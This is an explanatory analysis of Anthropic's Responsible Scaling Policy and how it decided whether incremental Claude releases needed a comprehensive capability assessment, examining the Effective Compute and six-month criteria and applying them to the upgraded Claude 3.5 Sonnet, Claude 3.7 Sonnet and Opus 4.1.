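# How Anthropic decided which incremental Claude releases needed a comprehensive assessment

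## What did Anthropic have to decide before each release?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has had a public Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. The policy covers how Anthropic tests its models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what protections a model with such abilities needs. Under the versions in force between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic did not have to run its full set of tests on every new model, but it did have to when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested.

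Whenever its engineers made a model somewhat better, Anthropic had to decide whether to repeat its testing or release the model on the strength of the last round. Testing takes about a month if things go well and involves outside experts, so retesting every model would tie up testers on some that have hardly changed. But if the company relies on old results, it may discover late that several small improvements have added up to a large one. This decision comes up more often when releases are smaller, and Anthropic was moving toward smaller releases. *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.1 in Dueling Releases With OpenAI*, a PYMNTS article citing Bloomberg, quotes chief product officer Mike Krieger as saying when Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 that the company had previously been "too focused on only shipping the really big upgrades".

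### How a model gets a little better

Developers build a model like Claude in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its general knowledge. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published with the model, describes several such steps: training on human feedback about the model's answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good behaviour or correct results), and Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic writes down principles and trains the model to follow them. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning to teach Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason at length before answering, a feature it calls extended thinking.

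A developer can improve a model without repeating pretraining, the big, expensive stage of training. Anthropic may have done this with the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Model Card Addendum* lists an April 2024 knowledge cutoff for the upgraded model, the same as the original's. This is consistent with new post-training on top of the old pretraining, but doesn't prove it.

Scores can also rise without further training. Anthropic tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and it completed 14.9% of them. After the testers improved the prompt and let the model take up to 50 steps per task instead of 15, it completed 22%. Using better prompts, tools and surrounding software (scaffolding) to get more out of an existing model is called elicitation. It complicates certifying a model as safe, because a test result depends on both the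 model and the methods people had for using it at the time.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level. To apply this commitment, Anthropic pairs Capability Thresholds with Required Safeguards. A Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which existing safeguards are no longer enough.

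The protections come in packages called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, numbered by strictness. Each has a deployment part, which guards against misuse, and a security part, which guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. When RSP v2.0 took effect, every Claude model was under ASL-2, which involves training the model to refuse harmful requests, detecting misuse automatically, and having security that would likely stop most opportunistic attackers. Under the much stricter ASL-3, the deployed system has to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the weights have to be safe from most criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. Anthropic expected the security part of ASL-3 alone to need roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

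RSP v2.0 had two Capability Thresholds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy such a weapon. This requires both parts of ASL-3.
- Autonomous AI research and development (AI R&D): the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up AI progress. This requires at least the security part of ASL-3, and Anthropic expected to need more.

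Automated research is hard to test for directly, so Anthropic set an easier checkpoint below it: whether a model can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. If a model can't, Anthropic considers it to be below the AI R&D threshold. Cyberattacks had no threshold, but Anthropic promised to keep assessing models' ability to carry them out, before or after deployment, and to decide later what level of ability should count as one.

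By the time of Opus 4.1 there were more thresholds, because version 2.1 of the policy, dated 31 March 2025, had split each one in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the split. CBRN-3 is the old weapons threshold. CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, and Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4, a standard it had not yet spelled out. AI R&D-4 is the ability to automate the work of a junior researcher. It requires ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

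A model reaches AI R&D-5, the dramatic speed-up, if it fits two years of growth in leading models' effective training compute into one. Anthropic estimated that this compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2 times from more computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from post-training, the last being an informal guess. Two years at that rate is 35 squared, or 1,225, which is roughly a thousandfold. The threshold requires at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to keep the weights from state-level adversaries.

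### From the first check to the decision

Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment. It compared the new model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment (the baseline model) to decide whether the new model was "notably more capable". A model could qualify through a large enough jump on automated tests or because six months of finetuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated. If it did not qualify, "no further testing is necessary" (RSP v2.0), though the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

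If a release needed a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic carried one out, and its staff compiled the evidence in a Capability Report. In the report, they had to argue that the model was far enough from each relevant threshold and recommend what to do about deployment. The chief executive and the RSO received the report and made the decision together. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

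The burden of proof was on Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had reached it, which for an ASL-2 model meant moving to ASL-3 safeguards and checking that ASL-4 wasn't needed as well. Anthropic acknowledged in RSP v2.0 that there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out. If the stronger safeguards weren't ready, the policy provided for interim measures, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed too, Anthropic was to withdraw the model or delete its weights.

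If Anthropic judges a model "not notably more capable" in the preliminary assessment, the policy doesn't require anyone to make the case that it is safe, or to write a new Capability Report for the chief executive, the board or the trust to read. The case for the baseline model has to cover the new model too.

### What a comprehensive assessment contains

RSP v2.0 and v2.2 list the same four requirements.

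1. Threat-model mapping. Anthropic works out who might cause a catastrophe, by what route, and which missing abilities currently hold them back. It also has to argue that it has left out no route that carries a substantial share of the risk.
2. Tests. These must give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills in question. Testers have to explain the results and check that a low score reflects the model and not a badly designed test.
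3. Elicitation. Testers must try about as hard as a realistic attacker would, with scaffolding, finetuning and expert prompting. They work on versions of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's refusals.
4. Forecasts. Anthropic estimates, informally, how much further training and better elicitation will raise the scores before the next round.

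The forecasts are most relevant to exemptions. A comprehensive assessment is supposed to leave a margin between the tested model and a threshold, so that ordinary improvements over the following months do not carry the model past it. An incremental release that skips the assessment uses up some of that margin. How concerning this is depends on how large the margin was and how good the forecasts are, and Anthropic called estimating such future effects "very difficult" in RSP v2.0.

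The assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the work involved. Anthropic tested six snapshots of the model, from an early version with little finetuning to the final release, with and without extended thinking where it could. In one set of trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, so scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model. Anthropic's threat analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and significant additional risk at 5 times or more. No participant produced a convincing plan free of critical failures.

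Deloitte's weapons experts also questioned the model over three days. The US National Nuclear Security Administration handles the nuclear and radiological testing, and Anthropic sees only the high-level results.

Some of the results were inconclusive. On a long virology task that Anthropic built with Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, a score below 50% would have counted as ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%. Normally, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team writes the Capability Report and its Alignment Stress Testing team criticises it. This time the first results were complicated enough that the two teams went through several rounds.

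Even within this assessment, Anthropic limited its testing, much as it did when deciding which releases needed a comprehensive assessment. The human trials used an earlier snapshot of the model, and Anthropic did not repeat them on the final version. It relied on the earlier result after checking that the final version's automated scores fell within the snapshot's range.

The best argument for exempting some models is that rushing makes testing worse, as Anthropic had experienced. The first version of the RSP required it to test every three months. In a review of that year on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic adds that the three-month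 schedule had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods.

However, Claude models were getting closer to the next threshold. After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. Three months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, which was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at some stand-in tasks for weapons work. Exempting a small upgrade is safer when the baseline model is far below the next threshold than when it is just under the threshold.

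### The three releases

Between October 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic applied the procedure to three releases that were, at least by name, upgrades of existing models. A week after RSP v2.0 took effect, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025, according to Wu's short note on the release, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Claude Opus 4.

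| Release | Date | RSP version | Predecessor | Safeguard level | Did Anthropic report a full assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | v2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ASL-2 | It reported "comprehensive safety evaluations", and also that the model "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | v2.0 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ASL-2 | Yes |
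| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | v2.2 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | No; it stated that the model did not meet the standard for one |

Both phrases in the first row come from Anthropic's addendum on the upgraded model, where they appear about a page apart. The statement about Opus 4.1 comes from Anthropic's addendum for that model, as quoted in *Opus 4.1 is an incremental improvement*. The safeguard level for Opus 4.1 comes from Bhakthan's *Claude Opus 4.1*, which summarizes the addendum second-hand and also mentions automated tests that Anthropic ran voluntarily. The predecessor is the model that each release replaced or improved on. It may differ from the baseline model, because under the RSP Anthropic compares each release with the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, however many releases ago that was.

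## When did the policy count a model as "notably more capable"?

The test takes up about half a page of RSP v2.0, in section 3.1, with three footnotes that do much of the work. Anthropic counted a model as "notably more capable" if it met at least one of two criteria:

- The compute criterion: the model does notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain of 4x or more in a measure called Effective Compute.
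- The six-month criterion: six months' worth of finetuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated, in calendar time.

Meeting either threshold is enough to require a comprehensive assessment, so a model is exempt only if its gain is below 4x and six months' worth of improvements have not accumulated. A full explanation of an exemption includes both findings.

This wording was in force for both Sonnet releases and Opus 4.1. In v2.1, Anthropic renumbered the footnotes but listed no change to the test in the changelog. The changelog describes new Capability Thresholds and a promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. In v2.2, Anthropic rewrote a note on which insiders ASL-3 security has to stop, and again left section 3.1 unchanged. The test lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic introduced version 3.0, which is built around Risk Reports.

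Section 3.1 opens by saying that the testing is meant to confirm that the ASL-2 Standard is still appropriate. That sentence was out of date by the summer of 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was already under ASL-3. Elsewhere in v2.2, Anthropic uses the same procedures to check whether an ASL-3 model needs something stricter, so the test probably carried over to ASL-3 models, with the next higher thresholds replacing the old ones.

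### Effective Compute

Language models improve along a fairly regular curve as developers use more computing power to train them. Anthropic used that curve to measure how much better a new model was than a baseline model, by estimating how much more training compute the baseline would have needed to do equally well. If the baseline would have needed four times as much, the new model was ahead by 4x in Effective Compute.

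The measure covers better algorithms as well as raw computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A company can therefore reach 4x by doubling the computation and using an algorithm that gets twice as much out of each operation. Anthropic estimated that leading models were improving fast enough to gain 4x in well under a year.

Here is a toy example with invented numbers. Suppose the baseline model scores 50 points on a test of coding and science, and each doubling of training compute adds 5 points. If Anthropic had trained the baseline with K times as much compute, it would have scored:

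50 + 5 × log₂ K

Four times the compute is two doublings, so the baseline model would score 60 with that much compute. A new model that scores 60 meets the compute criterion, even if Anthropic used much less than four times the baseline's compute on it. A new model that scores 57 has gained 7 points, which is equivalent to 1.4 doublings, or about 2.6 times the compute (2^1.4), so it doesn't meet the criterion.

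Now suppose Anthropic releases three upgrades in a row, each 4 points better than the one before, with no comprehensive assessment in between.

| Model | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | – | 1x |
| First upgrade | 54 | 1.7x | 1.7x |
| Second upgrade | 58 | 1.7x | 3.0x |
| Third upgrade | 62 | 1.7x | 5.3x |

No upgrade is more than 1.7x better than the model it replaces, but Anthropic has to compare each one with the baseline model, so the third upgrade is well over the threshold. If Anthropic compared each release only with its predecessor, it could keep releasing upgrades like these for years without a comprehensive assessment. Once Anthropic has assessed the third upgrade, that model becomes the new baseline and the count starts again from 1x.

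"Last" here means most recent, which may not be the most capable. If Anthropic had most recently assessed a small model, nearly any large model would be more than 4x ahead of it, and the rule would lead to extra testing. Anthropic also didn't specify which snapshot to use as the baseline when testers work on several snapshots of one model, as they later did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early snapshot with little finetuning would make a weaker baseline than the final release.

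The result also depends on choices that an outsider can't see. The second upgrade in the table scores 58, a gain of 8 points. If each doubling of compute adds 4 points instead of 5, that gain equals two doublings, or exactly 4x, and the upgrade needs an assessment. The choice and weighting of tests also matter. If a model gains 12 points on coding and 2 on science, equal weights give an average gain of 7 points, which is 2.6x at 5 points per doubling. Giving coding 80% of the weight raises the average to 10 points, which is 4x.

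Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its Capability Thresholds, and gave coding and science as examples. The policy does not specify the tests, the weights or the curve. Anthropic called the method an open research question and the concept "fairly new". It fixed the threshold at 4 but kept the option of switching to another metric in a similar spirit.

The tests have to be automated, so trials with human participants and interviews by weapons experts belong to the comprehensive assessment. The tests also have to be in risk-relevant domains, so getting much better at writing poetry or summarizing meetings doesn't make a model "notably more capable" under the policy.

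### The six-month criterion

Much of what makes a model more useful happens after pretraining or outside the model. Anthropic explains in the policy that it had no metric precise enough for these gains, so it measured them in calendar time. Once six months' worth had accumulated, the model needed a comprehensive assessment.

Preliminary assessments apply to existing models as well as new ones, so a model can in principle meet the standard after six months on the market even if Anthropic has done no further work on it and its weights are unchanged.

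This makes sense because a comprehensive assessment has to account for what could happen after testing. Anthropic leaves headroom in case, in the following months, a customer modifies the model through one of Anthropic's finetuning products or a thief steals it. Either could then build something that reaches a Capability Threshold. Someone using new techniques may get more out of an old model than the testers did, and more of these techniques become available as time passes.

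Six months is a crude measure of progress, though, and can trigger an assessment too early or too late. If progress is slow for six months, Anthropic still has to run a month of tests that reveal very little. If its researchers find a much better reinforcement learning method three weeks after an assessment, the six-month criterion doesn't require another assessment for more than five months. Anthropic knew this, and described combining these improvements into one overall metric as an ongoing area of research.

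### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO could order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither criterion, and Anthropic set no conditions on this power. When v2.0 came out, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as RSO from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer.

If a model improves sharply soon after the last assessment, and only through post-training, the RSO's discretion may be the only provision in section 3.1 that can lead to a new assessment. The section lets the RSO add an assessment but not waive one.

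However, the RSO's duties include making judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. Anthropic adds in a footnote that where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, it will follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive and aim to clear up the ambiguity in the next update. So the RSO can't waive an assessment that the policy clearly requires, but can decide that one isn't required where the wording is unclear.

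Anthropic updated the policy twice in the seven months after v2.0 without changing section 3.1. Perhaps nobody there had found the section ambiguous, or other changes took priority.

Anthropic also allowed for the possibility that 4x is too large an increase. If a comprehensive assessment puts a model just barely below a threshold, the RSO may limit further training to less than the "default" 4x until ASL-3 measures are in place. This limit is optional and doesn't change how soon Anthropic has to test.

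Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for models below the standard, but Anthropic must still meet its other ASL-2 duties, including publishing a model card (a document on the model's abilities and limits) for any significant new model. The exemption also doesn't affect Anthropic's separate promise to keep assessing cyber abilities. The wording also leaves Anthropic free to run extra tests.

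### Do gains from post-training count toward 4x?

Suppose Anthropic gives an already pretrained model a new round of reinforcement learning, and its coding scores jump. The last comprehensive assessment was two months ago, so the six-month criterion doesn't apply. Does the improvement meet the compute criterion?

There are decent arguments that it does:

- The compute criterion is about automated tests, and a finetuned model can take an automated test just as well as a freshly pretrained one.
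- In v1.0 of the policy, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or finetuning techniques. Under that definition, better finetuning raises a model's effective compute. A reader who knew the old policy might assume the term still meant the same thing.
- Even in v2.0, Anthropic included a factor of 3 for post-training when it estimated how fast the effective compute of leading models was growing. That estimate is part of the AI R&D threshold, a few pages after the definition of Effective Compute.

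But the arguments against are better. In v2.0, Anthropic defined a gain in Effective Compute as "a performance improvement from a pretrained model" and planned to track it during pretraining. The policy also uses the metric to decide when to pause training a model because ASL-3 security isn't ready, and that model is also in pretraining.

The six-month criterion is the strongest evidence that Effective Compute did not cover gains from finetuning and elicitation. In it, Anthropic says it is using calendar time because it has no metric for the effect of finetuning and elicitation, but it would have had one if Effective Compute already covered those gains. The changelog fits this reading, since it describes the six months as being for "accumulated post-training enhancements".

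The definition is slightly ambiguous, because an improvement "from" a pretrained model could be one that the pretrained model shows, or one that also includes the developer's later work on that model. The second reading, though, would leave the six-month criterion without its stated reason.

Under the narrow reading, an upgrade that reuses old pretraining can't meet the compute criterion, whatever it scores, because there is no new pretrained model to measure. Anthropic could improve the model a great deal through post-training and still wait the full six months before a comprehensive assessment, unless the RSO objected. That is an awkward result for a policy about catastrophic risk, since a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when it comes from reinforcement learning.

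On the broad reading, Anthropic would test the finished model and read the gain off the curve. In the toy example, a finetuned model that scores 62 would count as 5.3x ahead and need an assessment. This comparison may be unfair if the points on the curve come from pretrained models without finetuning, because part of the 12-point gain may only reflect that the new model has learned to follow instructions and answer in the right format. To avoid this, Anthropic would have to finetune the baseline model and the other models on the curve in a comparable way, which is more work than a preliminary assessment seems meant to involve.

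### When does the six-month clock start?

Anthropic didn't say which event starts the six months. The baseline is the last model that "underwent" a comprehensive assessment, so the period could start when that assessment began, when it ended, or when the model was released, which is usually some time later.

Suppose testing of the baseline begins on 1 March, the chief executive and the RSO make their decision on 1 April, and the model goes on sale on 22 April. Anthropic finishes an upgraded version on 10 September.

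| If the clock starts with | The six months end on | Does the upgrade meet the six-month criterion on 10 September? |
|---|---|---|
| The start of testing, 1 March | 1 September | Yes |
| The decision, 1 April | 1 October | No |
| The release, 22 April | 22 October | No |

Counting the six months from the start of testing fits the purpose of the rule best. The rule is about methods that the testers didn't have, and those begin to accumulate when the testers settle on the ones they will use. The forecasts in a comprehensive assessment also support this reading, since they run from the time of testing to the next round. If the six months started at release, they would leave out the weeks between testing and release, which the forecast covers.

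"Underwent", on the other hand, suggests that the assessment is over, which supports using the date of the decision. Nothing in section 3.1 supports using the release date, though it is the easiest of the three dates for an outsider to find.

The end of the period is also unclear. Anthropic could count up to the day it finishes training the new model, the day of the preliminary assessment, or the day of release. A model that is ready after five and a half months could reach customers after six and a half.

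Anthropic wrote that the comprehensive assessment and the decision should "ideally" be finished within about a month of the model reaching the "notably more capable" standard. If time is counted from the testing of the baseline, this allows roughly seven months from the start of one assessment to the end of the next.

This one-month period also starts when the model meets the standard, which can happen in the middle of training, long before any release. Section 3.1 doesn't mention releases. They come up later in the policy, where Anthropic says it may deploy a model if its capabilities are far enough from the Capability Thresholds or if the stronger safeguards are in place. If a model has already met the standard, it is hard to see how Anthropic could show that the model is far enough from the thresholds before finishing the assessment.

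### Where 4x and six months came from

The 4x figure is older than the "notably more capable" test. In v1.0, Anthropic committed to evaluating its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training. It also committed to testing them every three months to catch improvements in finetuning and tools. There was no separate preliminary assessment, but testers could start with something simple, such as a multiple-choice test, and skip the harder tests unless the model did well.

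In v1.0, Anthropic justified the 4x interval on the grounds that developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time, so a company that means to stop just short of a dangerous ability may overshoot. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give an early warning and aimed for a safety buffer of 6x. A model that only just triggered the warning would still need about six times its effective compute to become dangerous.

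The buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level is 6x. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, and Anthropic keeps training until the next test, at 4x. The model is then at two-thirds of the dangerous level, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for training to continue while the testers work. If Anthropic tested only every 8x, the model could pass the dangerous level before the next test. Anthropic thought that higher safety levels might call for a test every 2x, which would leave a factor of 3 if the buffer stayed at 6x.

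In v2.0, Anthropic kept the 4x criterion but dropped the 6x buffer, saying the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. That may well be true, but the case for 4x had been that it was smaller than the buffer. Without a buffer of known size, nothing in the policy shows that a gain of just under 4x can't carry a model across a threshold. The policy left that to the comprehensive assessment, which relied on informal forecasts and an unspecified amount of headroom.

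Anthropic also changed how it treated finetuning in the same revision. Under v1.0, gains from finetuning counted toward effective compute, so a large enough gain could trigger a test by itself, and the three-month schedule was a backup. Under v2.0, if the narrow reading is right, the schedule became the only fixed trigger for such gains, and Anthropic extended it to six months.

*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the new version as the product of a year of putting the policy into practice. Anthropic lengthened the interval in response to that year's rushed testing.

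### The argument over "routinely"

When v2.0 came out, one outside critic pointed out that the new schedule was weaker than the old one, and the interval between tests was indeed longer. The critic thought six months was fine for now but expected it to become a problem as models got closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. Anthropic would then be relying on tests from several months earlier when it could be testing the final model before release. The critic also granted that testing before every release delays the release and gives the company a reason to rush the tests.

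The critic also objected to the word "routinely" because Anthropic had written that it would "routinely" test its models, starting with a preliminary assessment, but not how often. If a comprehensive assessment only happens after a preliminary one, and the preliminary one has no set date, six months can pass without any assessment. The critic wanted Anthropic to commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

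A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the update, didn't understand the complaint. This employee read the policy to mean that Anthropic had already made exactly that commitment.

Another reader thought the commitment wasn't quite the same. The old policy seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round of tests within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long testing will take. The reader presumed this was also why Anthropic had been three days late. The new policy dealt with when testing starts, so a round that began on time could still end after the six-month mark. The word "routinely" meant that a round might not even begin on time, though the reader thought that was a drafting accident. The critic agreed that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but still objected, mostly because the wording makes it harder for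 an outsider to state what Anthropic has committed to.

The wording supports the employee's reading more than the critic allowed. A model meets the six-month criterion once six months have passed, even if nobody has run a preliminary assessment, and the month for finishing the work starts then. If Anthropic first checked in the ninth month, it would already be behind its own target. But the policy qualifies that target with "ideally" and "about" and sets no final deadline. The employee described a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, which would have been a stronger promise than the one Anthropic published.

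## What reasons did Anthropic give for testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

Anthropic gave one reason, in the last section of the model's addendum: "we remain committed to regular safety testing of all frontier models". In the same sentence, it said that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model it announced on the same day, "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in the RSP. So Anthropic presented the tests as voluntary. It added that regular testing helps it improve its methods and stay alert as models advance.

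Anthropic did not explain why the model hadn't triggered the protocol. The addendum gives no Effective Compute figure, count of months or baseline model, so readers have to infer the reasoning from other documents.

Other passages in the addendum make the tests sound more official. Anthropic says in both the introduction and the safety section that the two models had "comprehensive testing for potential risks in biological, cybersecurity, and autonomous behavior domains", in accordance with the RSP. "Comprehensive" had been a technical term in the policy for exactly a week, so a reader who knew RSP v2.0 could easily conclude that Anthropic had carried out a comprehensive assessment. More likely, Anthropic was using the word in its everyday sense, and "in accordance with" meant that the tests were consistent with the policy, whether or not the policy called for them.

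### What Anthropic tested

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much the model helped non-experts with related tasks. Testers also probed the model by hand. For cyberattacks, Anthropic used capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. For autonomy, it gave the model software engineering tasks, such as writing a code change that passes a project's tests, because Anthropic expects a model to get good at these before it can act dangerously on its own.

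The upgraded model did better than its predecessors in all three areas, which Anthropic attributed to better training and elicitation. Anthropic found nothing that called for ASL-3 safeguards and kept the model under ASL-2. It published no scores for the weapons and cyber tests, though the addendum has pages of ordinary benchmark results.

As described, this testing looks like a good part of a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic mentions improved threat models, new tests and stronger elicitation, which correspond to three of the four requirements in RSP v2.0. It doesn't mention forecasts, a Capability Report, or a decision by the chief executive and the RSO, though these may have existed. Anthropic could also have carried out a comprehensive assessment without being required to, so "did not trigger" doesn't fully settle whether the model had one.

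Anthropic also considered whether the model's new ability to operate a computer, by reading screenshots and moving a cursor, made its existing tests inadequate. It decided that without the relevant knowledge and skills, this ability was unlikely to add much extreme risk in weapons work. In cyberattacks, computer use might let novices run ready-made scripts, but people who need that much help probably lack other knowledge needed to pose an extreme threat. For autonomy, Anthropic thought that clicking through a visual interface was not necessary for the kind of software engineering it was testing for.

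That review compensates for a weakness in the compute criterion, because a gain is hard to express as a multiple of training compute when the baseline model barely has the ability. A model could also learn to operate a computer without improving much at coding or science, the areas Anthropic had given as examples.

### The June decision and the baseline

Four months earlier, Anthropic had made a similar decision about the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and explained it better. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, says that the model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" for the full evaluation protocol, and that Anthropic had last run that protocol on Claude 3 Opus. It does not say how close the new model came to 4x.

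The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on every reasoning, coding and vision benchmark that Anthropic reported. It solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus. Anthropic tested it for dangerous capabilities "even if not formally required by our RSP". The company cited its voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul AI summit to do targeted testing before major releases.

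For each risk area, Anthropic had set scores in advance that would suggest the model was getting close to ASL-3. The model stayed below those scores, but if it had exceeded them, the RSO, the evaluation leads and outside experts would have met to decide whether it needed more testing or stronger protections.

So which model was the baseline in October? Going by the June addendum, it was Claude 3 Opus.

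Some evidence suggests that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a comprehensive assessment too. Anthropic's policy updates page, in the entry for the day v2.0 took effect, links to overviews for both models under "past capability assessments". But v2.0 uses "Capability Assessment" as the title of its whole section on testing, which also covers the preliminary assessment, so a model on that list may have had only a lighter check.

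The same entry mentions an internal Capability Report in which Anthropic disclosed elicitation gaps in some of its evaluations. Under v2.0, a Capability Report is the product of a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic doesn't say which model the report covered, but if it was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic may well have considered that model fully assessed.

The June tests also differed from what RSP v2.0 would later require. Anthropic tested a version of the model with safety training, whereas v2.0 asks for tests on models without it. Anthropic used internal research techniques to get around the model's refusals, but warned that the results might still understate what a version trained only to be helpful could do. The June addendum also has no forecast of how scores might rise before the next round of tests.

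None of this is conclusive, because Anthropic wrote the June addendum before "comprehensive assessment" existed as a category. But Claude 3 Opus is the better answer based on the published record, because it is the only one of the two models on which Anthropic says it ran the full protocol.

### Counting the six months

Whether the upgraded model met the six-month criterion depends on the baseline. Since Anthropic didn't publish the dates of its assessments, the intervals in the table start from the release dates.

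| Baseline model | Release date | Days until 22 October 2024 | Six months end on | Six-month criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 232 | 4 September 2024 | Yes |
| Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 124 | 20 December 2024 | No |

Counting the six months from the tests instead of the releases probably wouldn't change either answer. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) includes the catastrophic-risk assessments that the RSP called for, so Anthropic had tested Claude 3 Opus by its release in March, and counting from those tests would only lengthen the interval. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have reached six months by 22 October only if testing had started by 22 April, which is unlikely because its training data runs into April.

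With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, the gap before the October release is under six months only if it is counted from May 2024, when Anthropic published a separate report on the Opus evaluations. But the criterion concerns new methods that accumulate after testing, so the count should start when Opus was tested.

The upgraded model needed a comprehensive assessment under v2.0, however small its improvement, if the baseline was Claude 3 Opus. If the baseline was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the assessment was not due for about another two months.

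### Did the upgrade gain less than 4x?

The compute criterion looks easier for Anthropic to satisfy, although the upgraded model was clearly better at some things. It fixed 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and similar issues from open-source Python projects, compared with 33.4% for the original. Its score rose from 64% to 78% on Anthropic's internal coding test, which resembles the software tasks Anthropic used in June to check for autonomy, and from 59.4% to 65.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

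On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 90.4% for the original. Without it, both models scored 88.7%. The similar scores fit with Anthropic having reused the original's pretraining, as does the unchanged April 2024 knowledge cutoff. But the scores are weak evidence, since a model that already gets 90% of a test right has little room to improve.

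A model can become much more useful without knowing more, especially at long tasks, where one bad step can ruin the attempt. To fix a bug from SWE-bench Verified, the model may have to write a script that reproduces the problem, search the code, edit it and run the script again until the bug seems to be gone. Graders then run tests the model has never seen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix takes ten steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 35% of the fixes (0.9^10), and at 93% it completes 48%. Post-training can produce this kind of improvement by teaching the model to check its work and recover from mistakes. A multiple-choice test would hardly show the improvement.

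The human ratings show a similar pattern. People who chatted with both versions preferred the upgraded model for coding only 52% of the time. Its large coding gains came in tests where the model works alone through many steps.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is an even clearer example. It solved 74% of the problems in the internal coding test, nearly twice as many as Claude 3 Opus, but scored lower than Opus on both GPQA (41.6% against 50.4%) and MMLU (80.9% against 88.2%). If two models differed only in compute, one would expect the one that is better at coding to be better at science too. Some other part of the training, perhaps the post-training, must have raised the coding scores.

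Whether gains like these count toward the 4x threshold depends on which of the two readings of Effective Compute applies. The narrow reading, which fits v2.0 better, counts only the pretrained model. On that reading, if the upgrade reused the original's pretraining, it gained no Effective Compute over the original.

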